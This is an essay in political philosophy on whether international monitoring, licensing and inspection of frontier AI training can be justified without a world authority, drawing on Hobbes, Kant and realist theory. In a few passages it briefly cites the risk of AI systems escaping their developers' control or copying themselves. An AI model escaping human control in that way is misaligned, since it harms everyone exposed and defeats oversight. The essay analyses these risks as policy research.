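# Whether international oversight of frontier AI training can be justified in a world without a common authority

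## The question and the argument from anarchy

International oversight of frontier AI training means arrangements under which states would watch, license or inspect the largest computations that produce new AI models, in each other's territory as well as in their own. The case for it starts from harms that cross borders. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points to chemical, biological and cyber attacks by people using AI, and to accidents with systems that fail in novel circumstances. A state can regulate its own developers strictly and still suffer from what developers elsewhere produce. But states have no government above them. A national regulator can fine a company or shut it down, while no body has that power over the United States or China. Many people infer that states must compete in AI as they have competed in weapons. Some of them conclude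 that international oversight is hopeless, while others think the same facts make it necessary.

### Anarchy, training runs and oversight

Theorists of international relations call this condition international anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that can make rules for them and enforce those rules. Anarchy in this sense can be orderly, since states still trade, deliver each other's mail and keep most of their treaties. But they lack a common authority, a power that can compel all the parties to keep their agreements. Realists, who put power and security at the centre of world politics, conclude that each state has to look after its own survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* describes the result as a self-help system and traces the idea in part to the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes.

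Training sets the numbers inside an AI model by running a large computation over data. A frontier training run produces a model at least as capable as any before it. Engineers measure the run's size by its compute, the chips and processing it uses, and count compute in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, defines large-scale use as thousands of AI chips running for several months. A computation of that size needs a large building and a lot of power, which is why people consider overseeing it. But Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years, so a FLOP threshold that catches every dangerous model today may miss equally capable ones later.

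Oversight covers monitoring, licensing and inspection. Under monitoring alone, an American company planning a training run above a size agreed by the US and Chinese governments would declare it in advance. Its data centre would produce tamper-evident records during the run, and a secretariat under both governments would compare those records with an inventory of chips. The Chinese government could not stop the run, but it would know that the run was under way. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, an article on what arms control can teach designers of AI agreements, works through a similar case and judges that an agreement providing only warning is weaker than a cap on capability but still useful.

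Under a licensing system, a company files a risk assessment and a security plan and cannot start training until an authority approves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) foresees national laws that require preapproval of frontier runs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further and propose that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict the scale of training outright, which amounts to refusing every licence above a set threshold. Permission to release a finished model is a separate matter. According to MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, American officials already use export controls to decide which models reach the public, but they decide after training is over.

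An inspection might begin when the joint secretariat notices that a data centre draws more power than its declared work explains. Inspectors would enter, count the chips and read the logs, under rules that keep them away from the model itself. Arms controllers call this managed access. Some national laws grant similar powers. As The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* explains, Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer AI services to the public, but no foreign inspector has that right.

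Monitoring requires a state to give up information, and inspection also requires it to admit foreign inspectors. Licensing requires it to accept that someone else may refuse it permission to train a model. The lack of a common authority matters most for licensing, because a state can treat a refusal as advice if nobody can enforce it.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument from anarchy runs as follows.

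1. *No common authority.* No power above states can make rules about frontier AI and compel every state to keep them.
2. *No assurance.* Without such a power, no state can be sure that the others are holding back, whatever they have promised.
3. *A high cost of falling behind.* A state that holds back while a rival goes on may lose an advantage that it cannot recover.
4. *Therefore compete.* Each state must train the most capable models it can, as fast as it can, and decline limits on doing so.

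Hardly anyone disputes that states lack a common authority. Chatham House, the London policy institute, finds that most international institutions cannot constrain states or the AI industry, and that the United Nations generally cannot override its members on technology.

The premise about assurance combines two doubts. One state may be unable to make another keep its word, and it may also be unable to tell whether the other has kept it. The absence of a world government explains the first problem but not the second, since a country can count its rival's missile silos from orbit without anyone's permission. How much it could learn about a rival's training run depends on chips, power meters, informants and spies, and on what access the rival allows.

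President Trump put the premise about the danger of falling behind briefly in September 2026, when he told journalists that "whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). Chatham House describes the prize as an advantage that rivals could not match. This forecast is contested. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites analysts who think that espionage would soon wipe out any lead, and the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from an AI far cleverer than people. If they are right, a state that fell some way behind could still survive quite well.

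The three premises support the conclusion only with a further assumption, usually unstated, that competing is less harmful than the alternatives. Rendall and colleagues reject this assumption because a state that races may lose anyway, may provoke a war, and may produce a system that escapes human control, in which case it makes little difference whose system it was. They quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who fear falling behind might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Someone who thinks the risk is that high can accept all three premises and still refuse to race.

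The argument's second gap is that its premises compare competing with holding back alone, while most advocates of oversight propose that all sides hold back together. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue from March 2026, a supporter keeps describing a mutual, monitored pause, and an opponent keeps replying that a unilateral pause would hand the world to China. The opponent is a caricature, but people do make this mistake. The argument from anarchy gives a good reason against one-sided restraint, but it counts against mutual restraint only if nothing can assure each side that the others are holding back too.

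The argument holds even if the rival is not racing. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign, at least in public, that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but the argument requires only that Washington cannot rule it out. If Washington speeds up for that reason, they add, Beijing may feel compelled to follow. This is an instance of the security dilemma, which Jervis (1978) defined in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* as a situation in which policies that make one state safer tend to make others less safe.

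### Futility or remedy

On one reading of these premises, oversight is futile because nobody can enforce it. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* reports the objection that even if the United States and China could agree to pause, they fear falling behind each other too much to maintain the pause. Other writers give different reasons for the objection. In *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention*, Hahn, of the National University of Singapore, quotes the AI company Anthropic's admission that the "incentive to defect quietly is enormous", since whoever carries on while others pause could inherit the lead, and that training is far easier to hide than missile silos. Chatham House argues that the United States sees no reason to bind by treaty an industry it could regulate at home, and that China cannot accept outsiders' access to confidential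 model weights, the numbers that training produces. The institute judges binding coordination difficult, if not impossible, under current conditions, though it allows that a crisis might change them.

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects on grounds of enforcement. Five recognised states had nuclear weapons when the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into being, and four more have acquired them since. On this account, most American allies did not build them because they trusted the United States to defend them, and the treaty had little to do with it. That may be right, but an American guarantee is not a common authority either. If it kept South Korea and Japan from building bombs, then states with no government above them can hold back when something other than a government makes it safe.

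The same premise supports the opposite reading. If a lack of assurance drives the race, then oversight that supplies assurance removes the reason to race. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) draws this conclusion most clearly. Wagman, a Harvard fellow who once chaired Israel's authority against money laundering, imagines American laboratories slowing down while China continues, then reverses the roles and finds the same problem. Restraint makes sense for each side only when it has enough confidence that the other is also constrained. Wagman argues that the two sides don't need to trust each other if cheating is so easy to detect and so damaging to the cheater that compliance is the better strategy. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, likewise presents verification,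 the methods one party uses to check on another, as a source of confidence that could allow more cooperation.

Those who call oversight futile and those who call it a remedy agree that states have no common authority, and both take the danger of falling behind seriously. They disagree about why states lack assurance about what their rivals are doing. The first group sees this as a fixed consequence of anarchy, while the second sees it as a shortage of information that states could correct. The second group has the stronger argument on this point, because states can observe one another without a sovereign. Whether the facts also support it depends on what inspectors could find out, and how soon.

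The more a state stands to lose by falling behind, the more it wants to know what its rival is doing, but larger gains from winning also tempt each side to cheat. A state in the lead that expects a lasting monopoly has no reason to give warning. According to War on the Rocks, verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where there is none.

### Three questions in one

Much of the disagreement over whether oversight "can be justified" persists because the phrase has three senses. It can mean that oversight would be prudent for each state that accepts it, because it would serve that state's interests. It can mean that states could keep the arrangement going with nobody to enforce it. Or it can mean that the overseer would be legitimate, with a right to be obeyed, which is different from obedience being useful.

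Most of the literature starts with states' interests. Wagman argues that neither Washington nor Beijing gains from losing control of systems that can copy themselves or speed up the development of their successors, so the two governments need to agree on little more than avoiding catastrophe. War on the Rocks sets narrower conditions even for an agreement on warning: both sides expect to continue development, neither believes that a small lead will last, and an emergency scramble to catch up would be worse than giving up secrecy. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and notes that the incentives to sign an agreement may be sensitive to the size of that gap.

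An agreement that benefits every party can still collapse if each would benefit more by cheating while the rest comply. States without an enforcer therefore need a self-enforcing agreement, one that each party keeps because keeping it serves that party better than breaking it. Finke models a ceiling on training compute among the NATO states and China in which no signatory can switch off another's chips. Little except reputation then keeps the parties compliant, and Finke advises letting them withdraw lawfully because a state that feels trapped is more likely to cheat. Finke suggests a notice period of four months, roughly the shortest time anyone has yet taken to build out a frontier data centre, so that signatories could resume training before an outsider caught up.

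Much depends on whether the other parties can respond in time to a breakout, a secret or sudden advance in breach of an agreement. Their response window is the time they have to act before that advance becomes decisive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which covers the detection of secret violations but not enforcement, proposes safeguards that would make a forbidden run take more than a hundred times as long. A delay that long would partly make up for the lack of an enforcer by giving the other parties more time to act, but it may not last. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from the principle that any capacity sufficient to violate an agreement must be under control, and they define an "enforcement breaking point" as the level of compute at which a given measure stops working. As dangerous capabilities require less compute,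 more actors can violate the agreement and enforcement gets harder. An agreement might therefore hold for some years and then fail, even if nobody's intentions change.

Even if the United States and China set up a scheme that suited them both, and both kept to it, it would still raise a question of legitimacy, because every other country would live with risks that two governments had judged acceptable. The Toda Peace Institute objects on similar grounds to leaving oversight to a coalition of democracies. It wants a body whose legitimacy reaches beyond any single coalition to have the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems, and it wants the states most exposed to biological and cyber risk to have a central role in setting standards.

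The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, a newsletter polemic of August 2026, merges the questions. It objects that a pacing agreement would benefit China, that nobody could verify Chinese compliance, and that an international committee would wield discretionary power over Americans. Answering one of these objections does not answer the others. Better sensors in data centres, for example, might help verify Chinese compliance but would not settle who should sit on the committee.

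### Who does the training

So far the parties have been states, but states do not carry out most frontier training runs. In late 2026 a few American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable models, and Chinese laboratories are some months behind. Chatham House observes that, outside China's state-directed laboratories, private firms make the most consequential decisions about AI development.

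Companies that share a government have a common authority over them, so the first premise is false of two rivals in California. Yet they behave much as the other premises would predict. The Associated Press' *The problem with slowing down AI* lists domestic competition and profit, along with rivalry with China, among the obstacles to a slowdown that the heads of several leading companies say they want. If firms race even under a shared government, anarchy cannot fully explain the race, unless the government doesn't restrain them because it fears a foreign rival.

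A government's promises about AI training also depend on private companies. If Washington promises that no undeclared run will take place on American soil, it is making a commitment about what private firms will do. Chatham House doubts that governments have the computing resources, expertise or legal authority to examine proprietary models or compel disclosure. It estimates that the £100 million Britain committed to its AI Safety Institute over two years was less than major laboratories spend in a week. MacCarthy's account of export controls suggests that governments do have some legal authority, since a government that can keep a finished model from the public has power over the company that made it. But that control begins only after the run has ended, and a foreign government that wants assurance about the run itself would need American law to cover training too.

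## Hobbes on states without a common authority

People who call world politics Hobbesian usually have in mind a few pages of *The Leviathan* (1651) in which Hobbes describes how people would live without a government. The book is mainly about civil war and how to prevent it. In the lecture *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, Bull (1981) notes how little Hobbes wrote about relations among states. Yet those few pages contain every premise of the argument from anarchy, as well as a reason for treating states differently from individuals.

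### Why fear makes people strike first

Hobbes starts by claiming that people are roughly equal in ability, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others. People of similar ability have similar hopes of getting what they want, and when two of them want something they cannot share, they become enemies. Whoever plants a field must expect others to come and take it, and whoever takes it faces the same danger from the next invader.

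Hobbes derives three causes of quarrel from this. Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence (mistrust) for safety, and glory for reputation.

Hobbes's case for striking first rests mainly on mistrust. A man who cannot be sure of his neighbours has no better protection than what Hobbes calls anticipation, which means mastering as many others as he can, by force or trickery, until he sees no power left that could endanger him. Hobbes argues that peaceable people have to do the same, because some men enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires. People who would happily live within modest bounds could not survive for long by defence alone while the conquerors grew stronger. The argument therefore holds even if only a few people are aggressive, as long as there is no reliable way of telling who they are.

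Hobbes defines war as a known readiness to fight, which lasts "during all the time there is no assurance to the contrary". He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. Two countries can therefore be at war in his sense for decades without a battle, if they have no assurance that they will not fight.

All three causes can drive an AI race. A government may push its companies ahead because it wants the profits, because it fears what a rival is building, or because it wants the prestige of being first. Inspectors who showed that a rival was keeping to an agreed limit would relieve the fear but not change the other two motives. How much that would achieve depends on which motive is strongest. According to Bull, Hobbes follows the Greek historian Thucydides in putting fear first, and by fear Hobbes means a reasonable expectation of future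 insecurity, which affects all states all the time. On that view, monitoring would address the main cause.

Bull also draws a less hopeful conclusion from the same pages. Two states that each seek safety through superior power cannot both be superior, so their interests really conflict, and clearing up misunderstandings would not end the conflict. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects better information to stop a race. But Hobbes's individuals seek mastery because they have no other way to be sure of their safety. Reliable information is therefore much more useful to a state that would settle for parity if it could be certain of it than to one that wants to be ahead in any case, which would only get a better estimate of its lead.

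### Promises between enemies

In Chapter 14 of the book, Hobbes explains how people might escape this condition. Everyone starts with a right of nature, the liberty to use his own power in whatever way he judges best for staying alive. Hobbes distinguishes this right from the laws of nature, which are rules people discover by reason for the same purpose. The first law is that everyone should seek peace as far as he has hope of obtaining it and, where he has none, use every advantage of war. The second is that a person should be willing to give up his right to all things, provided that others are willing too and so far as he thinks it necessary for peace and his own defence. He should keep only as much liberty against others as he would allow them against himself. If the others refuse, he has no reason to give up his right, since he would only make himself their prey.

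Such an exchange usually takes time, so at least one party has to trust the other in the meantime. Hobbes calls a promise of this kind a covenant. If both parties have still to perform and no power stands over them, any reasonable suspicion makes the covenant void. He argues that words are too weak to restrain ambition, avarice and anger, so whoever performs first merely betrays himself to his enemy. He makes the same point in a well-known line in chapter 17, "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Where a common power can compel both sides, the first party's fear that the other will not perform is no longer reasonable, and he has to perform.

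Hobbes limits what counts as a reasonable suspicion, and without that limit the line would make any treaty on AI training worthless. The fear that voids a covenant must come from something that happened after the parties made it, such as a new fact or another sign that one of them does not mean to perform, because a danger that did not stop a man from promising cannot excuse him from keeping his promise. A government that signed a limit on training runs could not then abandon it because the world has no government, since it knew that when it signed. It would need new evidence, such as an undeclared data centre. Under this rule, the lack of a common authority may be a reason not to sign, or to sign only with inspections, but it never excuses cheating afterwards. Hobbes applies the rule to rulers as well. A weaker prince who makes a bad peace with a stronger one out of fear has to keep it unless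 a new and just cause of fear arises.

The next chapter, *Of Other Laws of Nature*, withdraws much of this. There Hobbes holds that covenants of mutual trust are invalid whenever either side fears that the other will not perform, and that nobody can remove the cause of that fear while people remain in their natural condition of war. The two passages are hard to reconcile. The earlier passage works only if the parties can tell a reasonable suspicion from an unreasonable one, and in the state of nature each party judges its own fears. If both sides believed an inspectorate's findings, they would have a common way of judging.

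In the same chapter, Hobbes replies to the Foole, a character who thinks it reasonable to keep or break covenants depending on which benefits him. The Foole's best case is a breach so beneficial that the breaker can afterwards ignore other people's power as well as their reproaches. A government that hoped to gain an unbeatable lead from a secret training run would be reasoning the same way.

Hobbes first narrows the question to cases in which the other party has already performed, or in which some power can compel performance. He then argues that people should judge an action by what the actor could foresee, so a reckless breach that happens to turn out well was still unreasonable. In a condition of war, nobody can survive without allies. Someone who openly says it is reasonable to deceive his allies can expect them to accept him only by mistake, and no sensible person stakes his safety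 on other people's mistakes. A rebel cannot reasonably expect to seize a throne, and if he does seize it, he teaches others to do the same to him.

E-International Relations' *The Enduring Importance of Hobbes in the Study of IR* takes the passage to show that people have ample opportunities to cooperate without a Leviathan. That is true of parties who will need each other again and would notice a breach. Hobbes's reply is weaker against the Foole's best case. He does not deny that a man with enough power could do without confederates, but he argues that no one can reasonably expect to gain that much power. That is a forecast about seventeenth-century rebels, and it tells us little about AI. If a secret run could produce a lead that nobody could undo, the Foole has a point. Early detection weakens his case because others are less likely to keep trusting the cheater by mistake. A long response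 window weakens it further because the cheater still depends on them while they react.

### Why Hobbes does not ask for a world sovereign

Hobbes argues that individuals need a sovereign because promises are weak, but he stops short of concluding that states need one too, though his reasoning seems to imply it. He writes that kings are always in the "state and posture of gladiators", with weapons pointed, forts and guns on their frontiers, and spies in their neighbours' countries. He calls this a posture of war, but says that it protects the industry of their subjects and so does not lead to the misery of individuals without a government. People behind a guarded frontier can farm, trade and build, which a person with no state can hardly do because he cannot count on keeping what he makes.

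The National Interest's *What Hobbes Really Said* argues that Hobbes never meant the comparison between states and individuals to be exact. Once people have a state, the threat to each person's existence falls, and they have less reason to threaten foreigners. Their ruler also has concerns beyond survival. In chapter 30 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes defines the sovereign's office as securing the people's safety, which includes the contentments of life they earn by lawful work as well as bare preservation. He therefore valued foreign trade and the agreements it requires. He also thought leagues between commonwealths were lawful, and profitable for as long as they lasted. So *Leviathan* allows for limited agreements between sovereigns who remain armed.

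Other readers find further reasons in the text. Bull observes that people form commonwealths partly to resist attack from outside, and humanity as a whole has no outside enemy. Jaede (2015), in *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought*, points out that people can survive the death of their state, since they may submit to the conqueror, who usually wants living subjects. Jaede also argues that equality encourages attack among individuals, since anyone can kill anyone, but that rough equality deters it among states, since Hobbes thinks a people is numerous enough to be secure when no enemy has an advantage so visible that it tempts him to attack.

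Some modern writers think Hobbes should have extended his argument to world government. *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* (2022) offers two arguments from his premises. The first is that states may resemble individuals closely enough for his original argument to apply to them, particularly now that nuclear weapons can destroy a country suddenly. The second, which the article prefers, is that states are valuable only for what they do for individuals. Hobbes defended states because he happened to live among them, but his own test is whether an arrangement gives people peace, and the article holds that Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the failure to limit climate change show states failing that test. Bull concedes part of the case. He thinks Hobbes's theory gives a person no good reason to resist a world government established by conquest, provided that it could protect that person.

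The appeal to individuals is faithful to Hobbes. It shows that a world government would be justified if it protected people better than their states do, but not that it would do so. Bull reads Hobbes as thinking civil war worse than war between states, and the collapse of a world government would be a civil war with no foreign country to flee to. People who live under a working state already have most of what Hobbes's contract offers, so they would risk more and gain less than his individuals did.

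### A danger that no sovereign can keep out

Hobbes exempts states because rulers can protect their subjects' industry even while armed against each other. That reason would no longer hold if some technology could ruin every population whatever its rulers did.

Bull asked whether nuclear weapons had already had this effect. Earlier thinkers had good reason to consider states less fragile than people. Spinoza remarked that an individual has to sleep, falls ill and grows old, whereas a commonwealth can defend itself without depending on any one member. Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, held that war is a succession of blows with time to reconsider between them, and that a defeated state may recover. A nuclear war might consist of one blow and allow no recovery. Some writers inferred from this that the world needs a single government, and by the 1980s there were enough of them that *Nuclear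 Weapons and World Government* (1987) named the inference the Nuclear World Government Argument. Bull replied that nuclear weapons had not moved states in that direction. The fear of death had frozen the nuclear powers in their gladiators' posture, and many people thought that deterrence made anarchy more tolerable.

Deterrence works against an enemy who can be identified, who attacks on purpose and who wants to survive. It might therefore stop one state from using advanced AI as a weapon against another. It does much less to prevent the harms that lead people to propose oversight of training, such as an accident, an attack by a small group with a model built abroad, or a system that escapes its developer's control. Threatening to retaliate does not correct an engineer's mistake, and forts and missiles cannot protect a country if a foreign laboratory loses control of a system that can spread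 across the world. Hobbes's reason for treating states differently from individuals therefore fails for dangers of this kind.

This holds only if the danger is real and large. If governments can defend against advanced AI at home, or deter its use as a weapon, they continue to protect their subjects' industry and Hobbes's exemption still applies.

Even if the exemption fails, states do not necessarily need a world sovereign. A person without a government needs protection from everyone and in nearly everything he does, whereas a state with working courts, police and farms needs outside help against only one kind of danger and can limit the powers it grants to that purpose. Hobbes's individuals also live in continual fear of violent death, while people under the threat of an AI catastrophe would live as usual until it happened. Governments may therefore have a strong reason to act but feel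 little pressure to do so, which may also help explain why nuclear weapons did not bring about a world government.

A shared danger from AI may not unite governments for long. Hobbes warns in chapter 17 of *Leviathan* that people united against a common enemy return to war among themselves when the enemy is gone, or when some of them come to regard him as a friend. Governments that disagree about whether a more capable AI is a threat or a prize are already close to that second case. Hobbes describes a more limited kind of cooperation in *Behemoth*, his history of the English Civil War, which Bull quotes. He thought neighbouring princes were unwise to support each other's rebels, and should first make a league against rebellion and fight one another afterwards, if they had to. Two rivals could likewise agree on AI training to guard against a danger to both, while competing in everything else.

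### How much of a sovereign's work monitoring can do

Under Hobbes's second law of nature, each country must be willing to stop training if the others will, but none has to stop alone. A government that refuses even to discuss how to verify restraint cannot appeal to this law, because it has not tried to find out whether the others would restrain themselves. Hobbes still lets each party judge how much it must give up for peace, so the law supports a conditional offer without fixing its terms.

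Under a government, the sovereign's courts establish what happened, decide whether it broke an agreement, and punish the party at fault. *Of Other Laws of Nature* describes how states without a common authority can get some of this through arbitration. Hobbes writes that people who want peace will still dispute whether someone did a thing and whether it was forbidden, so they should submit to an arbitrator. Nobody is fit to judge his own cause, or a dispute in which he stands to gain if one side wins. When the two parties contradict each other about a fact, the arbitrator has to rely on third-party witnesses, since otherwise force will decide. Hobbes adds that mediators should have safe conduct.

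Suppose that a Chinese data centre draws full power for six weeks. Its operator says it is serving customers with an existing model, but American officials suspect a forbidden training run. If nobody else can inspect the data centre, each government will keep to its own version. Inspectors with access to the logs might settle what the chips were doing, though engineers would have to judge how well they could do so. The two sides might still disagree about whether a model that keeps learning while it serves customers counts as being in training. Sensor data cannot resolve that, so the two sides would need a clear definition or an arbitrator. In *Part II*, Hobbes writes of a covenant between a ruler and his subjects that when some allege a breach, others deny it and there is no judge, the matter returns to the sword.

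Monitoring does not punish violations, and Hobbes thought punishment essential. He argues that nothing can be called just or unjust until some power threatens a penalty greater than the benefit people expect from breaking their covenants. Whether states need such a power depends on what each prefers to do when the other complies. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by cheating even if the other keeps its word, whereas in an assurance game each prefers to keep its word as long as the other does. Commentators disagree about which game Hobbes described. *Why Hobbes' State of Nature Is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* states its answer in the title and lists John Rawls, Brian Barry and David Gauthier among those who saw a prisoner's dilemma. Eggers, in *Hobbes and Game Theory Revisited*, treats the question as still open. If governments are in an assurance game over AI, inspectors who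 report truthfully give them most of what they need. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, inspectors can only reveal the cheating to the governments it harms.

A state that learns early of a breach can resume its own training, withhold chips from the cheater, or shut it out of other agreements. States can impose these penalties without a common authority, and the penalties will deter cheating if the cheater loses more from them than it gained before the others reacted. Monitoring can therefore be enough without punishment from above if states have a long time to respond, but not if a breach becomes decisive within weeks of its discovery.

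Inspection can also do harm. Hobbes lists spies among the signs of war, and an inspector who reveals too much gives a rival what a spy would. If Jaede is right that states are safer when no one sees an obvious difference in power between them, a report showing that one side was far ahead, or had left its laboratories poorly guarded, might tempt the other to attack or steal. Inspectors would do better to report little more than whether each side was within the agreed limits.

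Some of the rules on covenants in *Part I* also bear on how to write such an agreement. A promise to accuse oneself is invalid unless it comes with an assurance of pardon. A treaty that relied on governments to confess their own companies' violations would therefore have to treat prompt confession leniently. A promise not to defend oneself against force is always void, so on this view no state can bind itself to keep complying when it believes its survival is at stake. This is a philosophical reason for following Finke's advice to let signatories withdraw lawfully.

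### Consent and the fear of despotism

For Hobbes, a ruler's right to be obeyed comes from consent. People create a sovereign when each says to every other, in effect, "I authorize and give up my right of governing myself", on condition that the others do the same. Each then counts as the author of whatever the sovereign does for the common peace. Lechner stresses in *Reply to Critics* that in *Leviathan* this authority differs from power. A greater power can always overcome a lesser one, whereas authority is a right to rule that subjects have granted, so an inspectorate could have authority without having an army.

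An international inspectorate would be much closer to Hobbes's arbitrator, whose authority extends only to the questions the parties have submitted, than to a small Leviathan, because states that admit inspectors keep their own judgement and weapons. Chapter 14 of *Leviathan* helps to define the limits of that authority. Hobbes argues there that whoever transfers a right also transfers the means of enjoying it, as far as he can, so a man who sells a mill may not divert the stream that drives it. By the same reasoning, a government that agrees to let inspectors count its chips has also agreed to let them into the building, but not to let them copy the model.

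Hobbes thinks a promise made out of fear is binding, so a small country that joined a scheme because the United States threatened to cut off its supply of chips would have to comply. Few people today would call an overseer legitimate on that basis. Another of his laws forbids anyone entering into peace to reserve for himself a right that he is not content to see reserved to everyone else, since people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. A treaty that let American and Chinese companies train frontier models but forbade Indian companies to do so would break this rule, even if India had signed under pressure. Countries that had not signed would have no obligation to the inspectorate, because they had not authorised it.

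Immanuel Kant accepted much of Hobbes's picture of relations among states but drew a different lesson. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) he proposed a federation of republics, meaning states with representative governments. As *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government* explains, this federation would have no coercive power over its members, and some critics therefore think it would differ little from the present system. Kant also had to explain how states that cannot trust one another could found a federation. According to Bull, he expected changes inside states to make it possible, because republics could cooperate in ways that earlier governments could not. Hobbes did not think a state's form of government affected how it behaved towards foreigners. He is the more useful guide to an agreement between Washington and Beijing, because it might be a very long time before China became a republic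 in Kant's sense.

Kant's warning about world government bears more directly on the powers of an overseer. He feared that laws lose their force as a government's range expands, and that a "soulless despotism" would destroy the seed of good and then collapse into anarchy. Scholars dispute what he feared. Pauline Kleingeld, who discusses the potential despotism of a state of states established by coercion in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), holds that he objected only to creating such a state by violence. *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* disagrees, because Kant conceded that civil society itself usually began with violence, and a violent origin alone would not make a state despotic.

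The choice between these readings matters little for inspectors who only observe and report in countries that invited them, but it matters more for a licensing body. On Kleingeld's reading, a licensing body with considerable powers could be acceptable if states had joined it freely, but not if a coalition had forced it on the rest. If Kant feared how much power a world government would have, as well as how it was formed, even free consent might not be enough. A body that could refuse any frontier training run would decide which countries may have the most capable AI, and its members might find that power hard to take back. Craig raises a practical objection in discussing whether the world needs a single state to prevent nuclear war. Craig expects illiberal nuclear powers to reject any solution that amounted to a Pax Americana, a peace on American terms, so such a solution would fail. China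 would have the same reason to reject an American-led licensing body, and without China the body could not restrain the rival that Washington fears most.

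## When insecurity forces states to compete

Twentieth-century realists based a theory of states on Hobbes's account of mistrust, but not on his view of human nature. If they are right, a government may race to train frontier AI without being greedy or confused, because any prudent government in its position would do the same. Yet several scholars who share the realists' assumptions conclude that prudent governments should often cooperate. The two groups disagree partly about what a given technology allows states to do to one another.

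### Self-help, uncertainty and relative gains

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz explained states' behaviour by their situation rather than their leaders' character. In a self-help system, states that neglect their defences suffer for it, and the others copy whoever has done best. Waltz compared this to a market, in which careless firms go bankrupt whatever their owners intended. On this account, an arms race can happen even if no state wants one.

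Self-help also makes states wary of bargains that would benefit both sides. An insecure state has to ask who will gain more, because its partner may turn the larger gain into military strength. Grieco made this argument in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) against scholars who saw cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation. Even if inspectors could rule out cheating, a state might refuse an agreement that benefited it because its rival would gain more. A pause in AI training would raise this problem. China might object to a pause that froze both countries where they stand, since the United States would keep its lead, and the United States would object if Chinese companies used the time to catch up.

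John Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) contains the harshest version of the theory. E-International Relations summarises its five assumptions: the system is anarchic, great powers can attack each other, none can be certain that the others won't, each values survival above all other goals, and each thinks strategically about how to survive. Mearsheimer infers that a great power should gain as much power over its rivals as it can. Waltz had thought that a state that grew too strong would drive others to combine against it, so a sensible state would seek only enough power to be secure. Mearsheimer doubts that a state can know how much is enough. Snyder, in *Mearsheimer's World*, praised the book as a major theoretical advance but disagreed with its pessimism.

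Mearsheimer's premise about uncertainty is the hardest for supporters of oversight to answer. However well inspectors can monitor a rival's data centres now, nobody can find out what its government will want in ten years. Even Jervis, who is much more hopeful about cooperation, concedes that leaders cannot bind their successors. A state that accepts second place in AI because its rival is friendly today is therefore relying on every later government of that rival to be friendly too.

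### Why self-help can favour restraint

Jervis starts from the same lack of a sovereign. His version of the assurance game is Rousseau's stag hunt. The hunters can trap a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any hunter who distrusts the others will go after a rabbit instead.

One of Jervis's examples is a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared three cases, in which only Britain built a line, only Russia did, or both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It left out the case in which neither did. People who compare an American AI race only with an American pause similarly leave out the case in which other countries pause too.

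In Jervis's view, the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what others do. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was relaxed about trouble on the Continent because it could still stop an aggressor once he had shown his intentions, whereas Austria, with strong neighbours on every side, could not wait. Anything that reduces the harm cheating does to its victim therefore helps cooperation. Jervis recommends dividing one large bargain into many small ones, so that each side risks little at every step.

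He recommends inspection for the same reason, and this gives him a partial answer to Mearsheimer. No inspector can guarantee that a rival will stay friendly, but early warning of a change reduces the need to prepare for one in advance. How much the warning helps depends on what a state has given up. A government that stops training but keeps its chips, engineers and power supply can start again when the warning comes, while one that has dismantled its data centres would need much longer. The realist objection is therefore much stronger against AI disarmament than against a pause that both sides could reverse.

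In "Realists as Optimists" (1994), Charles Glaser argued more generally that realists were wrong to infer a preference for competition from their assumptions. Self-help requires a state to choose the safest policy available, and racing can be dangerous because a state can lose an arms race or frighten a cautious rival. A government should therefore compare the risk that its rival will cheat on an agreement with the risk of having no agreement. In reply to concerns about relative gains, Glaser argued that states compete for security, and that one side's gain in security need not be the other's loss because a rival that feels safer has less reason to attack.

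In a later reply in *Security Studies*, Mearsheimer complained that Glaser's theory tells states what they should do but does not explain what they actually do. This is a weak objection to the claim that oversight would be prudent, because that claim is also about what states should do. The objection has more force as a warning about how rivals will behave, because if most governments race whatever theorists advise, a government that follows Glaser will often face a rival that does not.

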